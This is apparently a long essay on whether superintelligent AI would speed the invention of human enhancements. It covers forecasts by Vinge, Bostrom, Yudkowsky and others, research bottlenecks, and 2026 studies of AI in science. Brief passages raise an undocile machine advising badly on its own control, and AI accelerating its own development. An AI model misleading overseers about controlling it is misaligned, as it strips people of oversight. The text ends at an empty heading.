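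Hanson objected that people make the easiest improvements first, so the remaining design problems get harder as the designers get smarter, and the two effects may cancel out. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published that June, Hanson (1998) used the long history of economic growth to estimate that the world might enter a much faster mode of growth in roughly another century and a half.

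Alexander Chislenko, another contributor, disputed the step from hardware to intelligence. If programmers could model the mind of a small insect, he wrote, a millionfold increase in memory and speed would only give them many very fast insects.

Vinge took this kind of failure seriously. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why nobody had ever built a human-level machine, and he gave them "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. He did not claim that this was true. Taken literally, it would still allow steady progress, because the logarithm of something that doubles at regular intervals rises steadily, but it would rule out an explosion for as long as hardware kept to its old pace.

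Vinge also proposed a way to tell whether the singularity was coming. He would bet against it if people kept writing software line by line, as deterministic engineering. If they instead began to get results from very powerful hardware by non-deterministic, biological methods, it was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years the best systems might be easiest to describe by comparing them to animals. He was rather optimistic about the date, but the test was a good one. Developers now train their most capable systems instead of specifying their behaviour line by line, and then have to experiment on them to find out what they can do.

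At the other extreme, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought he could have a machine with superhuman scientific abilities running within five years, given as much computing power as a brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", a date he described as a target, not a prediction.

There is now some direct evidence about whether AI speeds up its own development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated this at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main conclusions. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The investigators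 saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

This counts against Hanson's expectation that harder problems would cancel out better tools, at least so far. It also means that the feedback began before AI had matched people at everything, which is earlier than Bostrom's argument required. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the conclusions. Faster progress can also have other causes. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best scores on its index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when leading developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A doubling of speed is also still closer to More's surge than to an explosion. Whether it grows into an explosion depends on whether each gain speeds up the next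 one more than the harder remaining problems slow it down.

### Whether people would choose to build it

Bostrom was fairly sure that people would build superintelligent machines. He thought each step towards them would be worthwhile in itself, bringing better medicines, less drudgery, entertainment or military advantage, and he saw no natural stopping point. He expected serious political opposition, if it came at all, only when machines were near human level and people began to fear for their supremacy or survival. Even then, he thought a ban would probably fail because of people's desire for profit, their curiosity and their ideology.

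Moravec doubted that anyone would spend heavily on human-like machines at an early stage. In his 1998 paper he asked why anybody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one imitation human when millions of real ones were available cheaply. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense only in the 2020s, when their "brains" would cost about $1,000. He overlooked that a developer can train a model once and then sell millions of people access to it, although he had made the same point about speech-recognition programs.

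Companies have spent on a scale that neither man predicted. Epoch AI reports that capital expenditure on AI is approaching a trillion dollars. According to its *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is faster than either of the rates Bostrom used, but it reflects the number of chips sold as well as their performance.

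Opposition has also appeared at about the stage he expected, some of it inside the industry. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions a call by the company's chief executive to slow the most advanced work. Kaplan discusses a proposal by his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, that each company commit to limits on its models and not cross them until it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The companies are still developing AI while they discuss these proposals to control its pace.

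### AI at the end of 2026

No public AI system met Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence by December 2026, but the best were very strong at work whose results a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured METR's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, mostly in software, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted the same coding and optimisation tasks.

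AI models did less well on tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning works best when a program can mark the answer at once, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research idea was good. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also requires wisdom, which is hard to train for the same reason.

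Bostrom's deadline of 2033 is still about seven years away. In his last postscript, in March 2008, he explained that he had presented only the case in favour and that, all things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. The hardware had by then passed his lower figure on schedule, but he saw no major breakthrough in general AI. That breakthrough has since come, through a method he had doubted, so the date he defended in 1997 now looks more plausible than it did to him in 2008.

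## Superintelligence as the invention that speeds up every other

Someone who wants a longer life or a better memory might wonder why it should matter to her whether anybody builds a superintelligent machine by 2033. The usual answer, and the one that ties the two projects together most closely, is that the machine would do the research. The argument has four premises:

1. New technologies come from research, and research is the work of intelligence.
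2. A superintelligence would do this work much better than people can.
3. It would therefore soon develop any technology that is possible at all.
4. Technologies that enhance human beings are possible.

If all four premises are true, a transhumanist does not have to choose between the projects, because building the machine is a way of getting the enhancements. Vinge had treated improving people and building machines as alternative ways to reach superhuman intelligence. In this argument the machine comes first and the improved people follow, perhaps sooner than if researchers worked on people directly. The third premise is the most open to dispute, especially the word "soon". The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that people would receive the technologies the machine developed.

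### Good's last invention

I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that the first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

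The same reasoning applies to drugs, since designing a drug is also an intellectual activity. But the reasoning rests on Good's definition, which covers only intellectual activities, and giving a drug to a thousand people and waiting to see who falls ill is mostly not one. The definition makes the second premise true almost automatically, at least for the thinking that research involves, but leaves the third open.

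Good added that the machine is the last invention we need only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as Vinge quoted him in 1993. Relying on this is odd, because a machine that was not docile might give bad advice about controlling it. Yet Good also wrote, in a line collected in *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

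I. J. Good expected the designers of an ultraintelligent machine to need a better understanding of the brain, and he offered a theory of memory and meaning adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Three decades later, Bostrom also expected Hebb's ideas to prove useful.

### Bostrom's list of 2003

In 1998 Bostrom listed superintelligent machines first, ahead of prospects such as long lives, mood control and uploading, but he did not suggest that the machines would bring about the rest. Five years later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that they would. He wrote that a superintelligence would be much better at science and engineering than any human, and possibly better than all humans combined. It would probably quickly develop any technology that people could already foresee, along with many that they could not. He expected the foreseeable technologies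 to include mature molecular manufacturing, and he listed eight of its applications.

| Expected technology | Would it enhance people? |
|---|---|
| Very powerful computers | No, though uploads would need them |
| Weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power | No |
| Space travel and self-reproducing probes | No |
| An end to aging and disease | Ending aging would; curing disease is treatment |
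| Fine-grained control of mood, emotion and motivation | Yes |
| Uploading | Yes, if the person survives the copying |
| Revival of people frozen after death | Not in itself; it restores a life |
| Fully realistic virtual reality | Not in itself; it changes surroundings, not capacities |

The list omits greater intelligence, perhaps the enhancement that transhumanists discussed most. Bostrom added it near the end of the paper, writing that a superintelligence could help people vastly increase their intellectual and emotional capacities. He also offered two routes to an indefinite lifespan, either reversing aging with nanotechnology-based medicine or uploading.

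Bostrom introduced all eight as applications of molecular manufacturing, so the list depends heavily on one unproven technology. Ordinary biology might end aging without it, but a reader who doubts that anyone will ever build things to atomic precision has much less reason to expect the revival of frozen patients. The list also includes weapons. A machine that could end aging could presumably disarm a nuclear power too, and whoever controlled it might care more about disarming that power than about ending aging.

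Bostrom wanted designers to give a superintelligence philanthropic goals, and he warned that they might instead make it serve only themselves or the people who had commissioned it. If the benefits were vast enough, he thought, it would matter less how people divided them than that everybody got some, because even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life. Giving everyone a share would satisfy the demand for wide access that he made in *Transhumanist Values* the same year. But this depends entirely on the designers getting the goals right, and he thought complacency was least justified there.

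### A method of inventing and an inventor

Economists have two concepts that help describe what kind of invention this would be. The first is the *general-purpose technology*, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg analysed in 1995. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, give the three usual criteria: many sectors use it, it prompts further inventions in those sectors, and it keeps improving rapidly. The electric motor, a standard example, transformed farming, shops and house-building as well as factories.

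The second concept, "the invention of a method of inventing", comes from Zvi Griliches, who studied hybrid corn in the 1950s. He applied the phrase to double-cross hybridisation, a systematic way of crossing lines. Breeders had previously concentrated on self-fertilising corn to get increasingly specialised natural varieties, but now they had a procedure for producing many new varieties, each suited to a different place.

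A method of inventing need not be a general-purpose technology. The OncoMouse, a mouse engineered for research, changed how scientists do biomedical studies, but it is no use in aircraft design. Lenses had a much wider effect. They were immediately useful in spectacles, and in microscopes and telescopes they let people study whole fields that had been out of reach. Cockburn and colleagues thought that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, might be both a method of inventing and a general-purpose technology, as digital computing had been. One of their examples was the company Atomwise, which used neural networks to predict which molecules would make promising drugs. When they wrote, no drug found this way had reached the market.

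A superintelligence would fit both concepts, but Bostrom denied that it would be just "another tool that will add incrementally to human capabilities". In effect, he argued that it would be an inventor. People have to decide which lines of corn to cross or what to put under a microscope, but a superintelligence could make those decisions itself because it could form its own plans. It could also improve its own code and design better hardware to run on. Once one existed, a second would cost almost nothing apart from its computer, so first-rate researchers would be about as plentiful as suitable computers. He also thought the last stage, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, might take days rather than years.

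Bostrom concluded that people should be wary of predicting the arrival of superintelligence from the history of other breakthroughs. That is a fair answer to the claim that new technologies always spread slowly, but it means optimists cannot use that history as evidence either. No past invention has delivered everything physically possible within a few years, and the claim that superintelligence would do so rests on reasoning alone.

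Cockburn and colleagues give one reason general-purpose technologies take time to have their full effect. Most of the gains come from further inventions in each sector, which also make the original technology more valuable to everyone else. A firm that makes such an improvement captures little of that wider benefit, so firms invest less than would be best for all of them. A superintelligence could make many of the further inventions itself, but people or machines would still have to build the new factories.

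### What the slow steps do to the total

Research includes steps that better thinking does not shorten, such as waiting for cells to grow. This was part of More's objection in 1998, and a simple formula shows how much it matters. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 80% of the work runs 100 times faster, the whole project runs about 4.8 times faster (1 / (0.2 + 0.008)). A ten-year project with eight years of thinking and two of experiments would then need 29 days of thinking, but it would still take a little over two years. Computer engineers use this formula, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

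| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

In the second row, going from a hundredfold speed-up to an infinite one adds almost nothing. If the slow part is a fifth of the work, no mind, however intelligent, can make the whole more than five times faster. The objection therefore refutes the "soon" in the third premise even if the second is entirely true.

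However, the formula treats the slow part as fixed, and AI might shrink it. A cleverer researcher might choose better experiments and need fewer. AI might also replace some experiments with simulations, or invent instruments that give results sooner. If AI also halved the experimental work in the example, the factor would rise from 4.8 to about 9.3, a far bigger gain than any further increase in the speed of thought could bring.

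Laboratories can also run many projects at once. A thousand teams might make a thousand times as many discoveries a year, even if each project takes two years. That would speed up science as a whole, but it would do less for a person waiting for one particular discovery, and least for a woman of eighty who needs a treatment for aging that takes ten years to test.

### Two readings of the same limits

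In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan extended the bottleneck objection from the laboratory to all of society. They compared AI to electricity and expected its effects to be profound but to take decades. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: somebody invents a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. For a drug that slowed aging, the last stage might include new rules on pensions and on who pays for treatment.

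In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied to critics who thought they had neglected the possibility of AI improving itself. They argued that many of the limits on AI's power are outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. This directly challenges Bostrom's picture, in which better code and hardware lead to all other advances.

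They did not predict that AI would stop improving. They wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, just as a disappointing model should not make anyone more confident in it. This is consistent with a claim about AI's effects rather than its capabilities, but it means that no benchmark result can count against them. A test of their view has to measure how fast the world outside computers changes. They also declined to say what might follow once AI is far more advanced than it is today. So they have given transhumanists a reason to expect a long wait, but much less reason to think that the technologies on Bostrom's list will never come.

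Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used to work in biology and neuroscience. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he considered a similar list of obstacles but made a very different forecast. He imagined a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks and direct experiments, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He listed what would hold it back: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too complex to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

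He based his case for speed in biology on an estimate that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR, a method for editing genes. He gave several reasons for thinking that good ideas, rather than slow experiments, limit how often they occur. The same few researchers often make several of them. Many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists knew of the CRISPR system in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Most also do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

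Amodei guessed from this that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He was very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others. The formula allows a tenfold speedup only if the steps that AI cannot shorten make up less than a tenth of the work. Nobody has measured this share for biology as a whole. Amodei and his opponents agree that the slow steps determine how much AI can speed up biology, and much of their disagreement is about how far AI could shorten those steps.

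The CRISPR example is good evidence that people overlook valuable ideas. It is weaker evidence about the typical discovery, because CRISPR is famous for having worked, and for every such idea there may be many that looked just as good until someone tested them. Repeat discoverers also tend to have well-equipped laboratories, so talent may not be the only reason for their success.

Amodei's predictions overlap a good deal with Bostrom's list. Within that five-to-ten-year period, he expected cures for most diseases, human lifespans of about 150 years, and much greater control over mood, concentration and the quality of everyday experience. He thought uploading was almost certainly possible in principle, but did not expect it within that period, even with powerful AI. He defended the figure of 150 by noting that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. As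 he acknowledged, most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, often in childhood. Preventing these deaths does not slow ageing, so the trend offers little support for his prediction. He also cited more relevant evidence, that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% and some turtles live for 200 years. This shows that longer lives are biologically possible for some animals, but not how many years it would take to achieve them in humans.

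In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI word for word and turned to its dangers, so his warnings concern the same kind of AI as his hopes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as doubting that our social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield such power.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan repeated that their economic argument depends on the speed of diffusion. With three colleagues, they also examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticised Google for describing a prompt of many thousands of lines as a single prompt and for not releasing the code, but they counted the experiment as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

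That same month they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal at all. By their account, he accepted their argument about jobs but rejected their view of the risks. They agreed that a person who wants to misuse AI does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Something similar may be true of enhancement. A determined transhumanist could take an experimental longevity drug without waiting for regulators or insurers, though he would have to wait decades to find out whether it had worked.

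### Where scientists save time

Between September and November 2026, three of the largest AI companies published studies of how scientists use AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) came from a team at Google, Google DeepMind, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other institutions. It combined about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the researchers used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research.

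Someone who saves seven hours in a 40-hour week does the same work in 33 hours. That is a speed-up of about 1.2 times, which is useful but far less than tenfold. The figure also relies on the scientists' own estimates, which may be too generous because people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help.

Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly half of the researchers surveyed had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The researchers also reported spending substantial time checking what the AI produced and shifting towards safer questions. The bottleneck had moved to physical experiments and validation. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble that discovery is still constrained by tasks that AI may not yet be very good at.

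For Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues classified about 207,000 research sessions with the company's Claude models. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) summarizes the main results in Korean. In ordinary Claude conversations, data analysis made up 33.7% of the use and writing 32%. In a separate survey, 528 scientists considered generating ideas and collecting data the most important parts of research, but they used Claude much less for these, and hardly at all for most physical tasks.

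The Anthropic team then used an economic model to estimate how far AI could raise scientific output. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese news report, full use of current abilities would let AI take over 27% to 52% of the working hours in a new piece of research, with a median of 38%. Output would roughly double in statistics and computer science. If AI also did every other non-physical step, output in these fields could rise 15 or 16 times.

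The simple formula gives similar numbers. Removing 52% of the hours makes the work 2.1 times faster, and removing 38% makes it 1.6 times faster. A sixteenfold gain is possible only where physical work is about 6% of the total, which is plausible in statistics but far too low for most of biology. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) accordingly reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. The Anthropic team presented all these figures as scenarios, not forecasts.

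Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, checks or changes, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. In an accompanying survey, 98% expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that the 250 respondents answered a hypothetical question about the future, so the result does not show that discovery has already become faster.

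All three companies sell AI to scientists and would benefit from large estimates of its value, so their figures for time saved deserve some caution. Their agreement that gains in some tasks leave others as bottlenecks is more convincing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) makes the same point and calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for people who fund science.

Together, the studies show that reading, writing, coding and data analysis have become faster, and that scientists now have more ideas than they can test. They do not show that experiments have sped up to match. Hall's report for Scientific American makes this distinction in its title, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

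### A field without laboratories

Mathematics is close to a natural experiment on the third premise, because mathematicians do not have to wait for cells to grow and a computer can check a finished proof. In November 2025, Duraisamy predicted in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that AI would not "solve" mathematics in 2026 but might completely transform how people do it within a couple of years. His reason was that the path from an insight to its verification is short.

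AI transformed mathematics in less than a year. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 research papers in mathematics. *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (Calegari, 2026) called the release a watershed in the history of the subject. Recent AI results also include a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. When the work has almost no slow part, a machine that thinks better than people can produce in weeks what they had failed to produce in generations. These results are the best evidence so far for Good and Bostrom's argument, and they come from systems that are not yet superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

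Even in mathematics, there are new slow steps, because other mathematicians have to read the OpenAI papers, correct them and decide what matters. Calegari complained that the papers were atrociously written and did not credit earlier work properly, and that some were wrong. He added that they had done very little to solve the central problems of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures that connects number theory with other parts of mathematics.

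Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argued that mathematicians should decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it. Those decisions also take human time, which is not a fault in the machine. Mathematics can also advance a great deal without enhancing mathematicians, because a person who understands none of the new proofs is no cleverer than before.

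### From a molecule to a longer life

The argument has to hold in medicine if it is to give transhumanists what they want. AI has improved the early stages of medical research. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators at Google DeepMind a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the same company's AlphaProteo designs new proteins. Amodei took their success as proof of principle because they did much better than decades of careful physical modelling, though he called them narrow tools in a narrow domain.

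But a predicted shape or a designed protein is a proposal until somebody makes the molecule and finds out what it does. According to Duraisamy, a system might design promising drug candidates in hours, but chemists still have to synthesise them and test them in mice, and then doctors have to test them in people, which takes years. Robotic laboratories and computer simulations of patients could shorten some of this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental validation as still expensive and slow, and finds the clearest breakthroughs in fields that already had plenty of good data, such as structural biology.

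Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge trial to separate its effect from chance, whereas a drug with a large effect needs a smaller one. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thought two months would have been enough. This is the strongest answer to the bottleneck objection in medicine, because it explains how AI could speed up trials by finding much better drugs.

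A vaccine's effect on infections shows within months, and some of the enhancements on Bostrom's list would also show their effects quickly. People who take a stimulant such as modafinil can notice a difference in alertness the same day, so researchers could find out quickly whether a better one works. They would still need to follow healthy volunteers for years to rule out rare or delayed harms, and healthy people have less reason than patients to accept those risks.

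Treatments for aging are much harder to test, even if their effect is large. If a drug doubled the remaining lifespan of healthy forty-year-olds, death rates with and without it might look similar for many years. Amodei proposes using a reliable biomarker, a measure of how fast a person is aging that stays accurate even when researchers develop drugs specifically to improve it. A trial might then take one year instead of thirty. Researchers would first have to show that people whose biomarker improves live longer, and the most direct way is to wait and see how long they live. Short-lived animals and old medical records could provide some of the evidence sooner, and a very capable AI might learn more from them than people can.

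Faster invention might not help with mind uploading at all. A superintelligence could quickly perfect the scanner and the software without settling whether the first patient had survived, because a survivor and an excellent copy would both report feeling fine.

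## Whether machines would outrun enhanced humans

If a superintelligent machine is going to do the research that lets people live longer or think better, it has to come before those enhancements. In the early 1990s that order was far from obvious. People were already intelligent and computers were not, so enhancing people seemed to have a head start of several hundred million years of evolution. Vinge thought this head start would probably be decisive, but Yudkowsky thought a machine would overtake enhanced humans anyway.

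### Vinge's head start

Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence, and only biological improvement of the brain could work without better computer hardware. His "intelligence amplification" relied mainly on networks and human-computer interfaces.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a version of the same paper, thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely much easier than building pure AI. In humans, he wrote, "the hardest development problems have already been solved". A working brain already has sight, language and common sense, so someone enhancing it doesn't have to find out what a mind is and then build all of it, as someone starting from a computer does. As what he called a conjectural precedent, Vinge cited the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals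 and later displaced it.

Vinge is right that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making an intelligent brain, but it doesn't follow that improving a brain is easier than building AI. We have no record of how evolution's solutions work, and nobody can copy a living brain, change one part, test the result and undo the change. To make a brain much better, an engineer may need the same understanding that Vinge thought only AI required. Experiments would also be slow. Vinge suspected that a fast connection to the brain would work only if it were present while the brain was forming, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, but the same experiment in humans would take a whole childhood.

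He also could not have known that AI developers would be able to use what evolution had produced too. By training language models on human writing, they avoided having to work out "what we really are", as Vinge put it.

### One stage or two

In September 1998 Hal Finney, a regular contributor to the Extropians' list, pointed out that advanced AI doesn't seem to cause the singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. People in the story acquire something like telepathy and merge into a group mind. Yudkowsky replied that most of Vinge's fiction relied on enhanced people, and that this made for good stories because enhancement is slow. He described enhancement as "a two-stage cycle" in which minds improve a technology and the technology then improves minds. An AI that can redesign itself has only one stage. He expected a real singularity to come from AI.

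The length of a cycle matters a lot. Suppose, hypothetically, that each human or machine cycle makes the designers 10% better at designing. If the human cycle takes 25 years, because the improved designers have to be conceived and grow up, then the human designers are 10% better after 25 years. If the machine cycle takes six months, the machines complete 50 cycles in the same period and become about 117 times as good (1.1^50). This assumes that the fiftieth improvement is as easy as the first, which Hanson had already given reasons to doubt. But even if later improvements were harder, the machines could lose most of their gains and still be far ahead.

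The routes therefore differ in timing rather than logic, as a 2014 online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* illustrates. In the comments on *SRG 4*, one of the group's weekly posts, a participant rewrote I. J. Good's argument so that an ultraintelligent person sets off the intelligence explosion by improving other people, and asked whether this worked. Another thought it did, with the same caveats as the original. A third objected that even a person far cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann could not be an expert in every field at once, because nobody has enough time to learn them all. Machines avoid much of that problem, since developers can copy what one machine has learned to others.

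Yudkowsky (1996) put the case for machine speed in its simplest form two years before his reply to Finney. His argument, in *Nanotechnology*, assumes that computers double in power every eighteen months and that the researchers responsible are eventually computers themselves. The first doubling after that takes eighteen months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and so on. These intervals add up to three years, at which point computing power would be infinite. Assuming 10¹⁷ operations a second for the brain and 10¹² for the computers of the day, he arrived at a date of about 2025.

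The arithmetic is correct. A factor of 100,000 is 16.6 doublings, or 25 years, and the final three years bring the date to late 2024. However, he admitted in the same message that the argument was "totally implausible" as it stood. Chip factories would not be built twice as fast just because their designers thought twice as fast. The contrast with people still holds, since human neurons run at about the same speed in every generation.

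### Algernon's Law

Before Yudkowsky argued against the human route in 1998, he had written a guide to enhancing intelligence by brain surgery. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced the guide to the list, along with the principle it was named after: "Any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name refers to Algernon, the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose greatly increased intelligence doesn't last.

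If a single easy mutation could make people much cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have occurred and spread by now. Since people don't have it, either the change isn't easy or it has a drawback. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) still saw hope for enhancement. A change can make us less likely to pass on our genes and still be good for us, and engineers can combine changes that would each be harmful alone, which natural selection can hardly do.

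He accepted this trade-off in his own method. He supposed that the mind consists of many modules and that particular emotions call up particular modules. If surgeons implanted a device that constantly stimulated one emotion, the brain would give more neurons to the associated ability and fewer to others. The result would be a "Specialist", brilliant at one kind of thinking and worse at the rest. The brain reallocates its resources most readily in childhood, so after trials on chimpanzees the patients would have to be children. He wanted their informed consent, "and not from their parents", but did not explain how an infant could give it. The link between emotions and abilities was also his own conjecture, and he had little support for it except that it seemed to make evolutionary sense.

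According to the guide, he thought enhancement would be slow because a method that has to begin in infancy cannot produce a working scientist for about twenty years. In his reply to Finney, he conceded that a few Specialists might help write the last lines of the AI's code, "but we will not actually be the Singularity".

Finney (2002) made two good objections to the law. First, humans have had perhaps 50,000 generations since their intelligence began to pull away from that of other apes. Bacteria that divide every hour go through that many in about six years, so evolution may have missed some fairly simple improvements. Second, some old drawbacks no longer matter. A baby with a larger head was once likely to die at birth, but a surgeon can now deliver it by Caesarean section.

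Yudkowsky had explained the same day that he used the law as a filter. Science-fiction writers often treat intelligence as a setting that someone could turn up, but under the law an inventor should first ask why evolution hasn't done so. By then he had softened his wording. In 1996 he wrote that any simple enhancement was a disadvantage. By 1999 he had limited the law to simple *major* enhancements, and in 2002 he wrote that an attempted one was "probably" a disadvantage. The weaker version is more believable and is still a useful warning about pills.

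### The dates in the plan

In an appendix to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky compared the routes by estimating when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current rate and none of the others came first to speed it up.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate in 2000 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced nanotechnology | 2010 | Nobody has it |
| Adults re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 | None |
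| AI | 2020 | Not yet superintelligent, but superhuman at some research |
| Headbands that link mind and computer | 2020 | None that makes a healthy person much cleverer |
| People modified as children start to contribute | 2030 | None known |
| Uploading | 2040 | Nobody has uploaded a human |

By these estimates, re-engineered adults would come five years before AI. Yudkowsky still chose AI because it was "easy" to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate, so a determined effort might bring it forward to 2010 or even 2005. Uploading was further away and harder to accelerate.

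He was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to weapons that could wipe out humanity, and he saw no use in a route that would take longer than that. He told readers who would prefer a singularity that began with uploaded humans not to obstruct AI, since fighting among themselves would only make nanotechnological war more likely. This part of the argument has held up much less well than his remark about investment. The weapons have not appeared, so the deadline that seemed to rule out the slower routes was not real.

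### Bostrom's comparison

Bostrom compared the routes more systematically in the second chapter of *Superintelligence*. He thought AI might well come first, though he found it hard to say how long it would take. Uploading depends less on theoretical insight and more on equipment, such as better microscopes and bigger computers, so observers should be able to see it coming. Researchers would probably emulate a worm first, then perhaps a honeybee, a mouse and a monkey. They had known since the mid-1980s how the 302 neurons of one roundworm connect, but still had not emulated it by 2014. He ruled out human uploads for about the next fifteen years.

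He also doubted that uploading would come first, even if it advanced quickly. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he wrote that efforts to copy a brain would probably lead to brain-like AI before they succeeded. An engineer who has learned how part of the brain computes can use that method in a machine without waiting to reproduce a whole brain.

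Bostrom was confident that biological enhancement could work, but also that it would be slow. He allowed five to ten years to collect enough genetic data, ten for parents to adopt the technique widely, and twenty to twenty-five for the children to grow up, a total of 35 to 45 years, or 2049 to 2059. It might eventually produce people cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, which he counted as a weak form of superintelligence. He thought machines could become far more intelligent than that, partly because transistors already switched about ten million times faster than neurons. He did not expect much from brain implants. He thought better organisations and networks would help people solve problems sooner than genetics could, but mostly by small steps.

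He still called enhancing people first perhaps "the most attractive path" to machine superintelligence. He was judging which order would be better, largely for safety reasons, rather than predicting which was likely.

### The best of ten embryos

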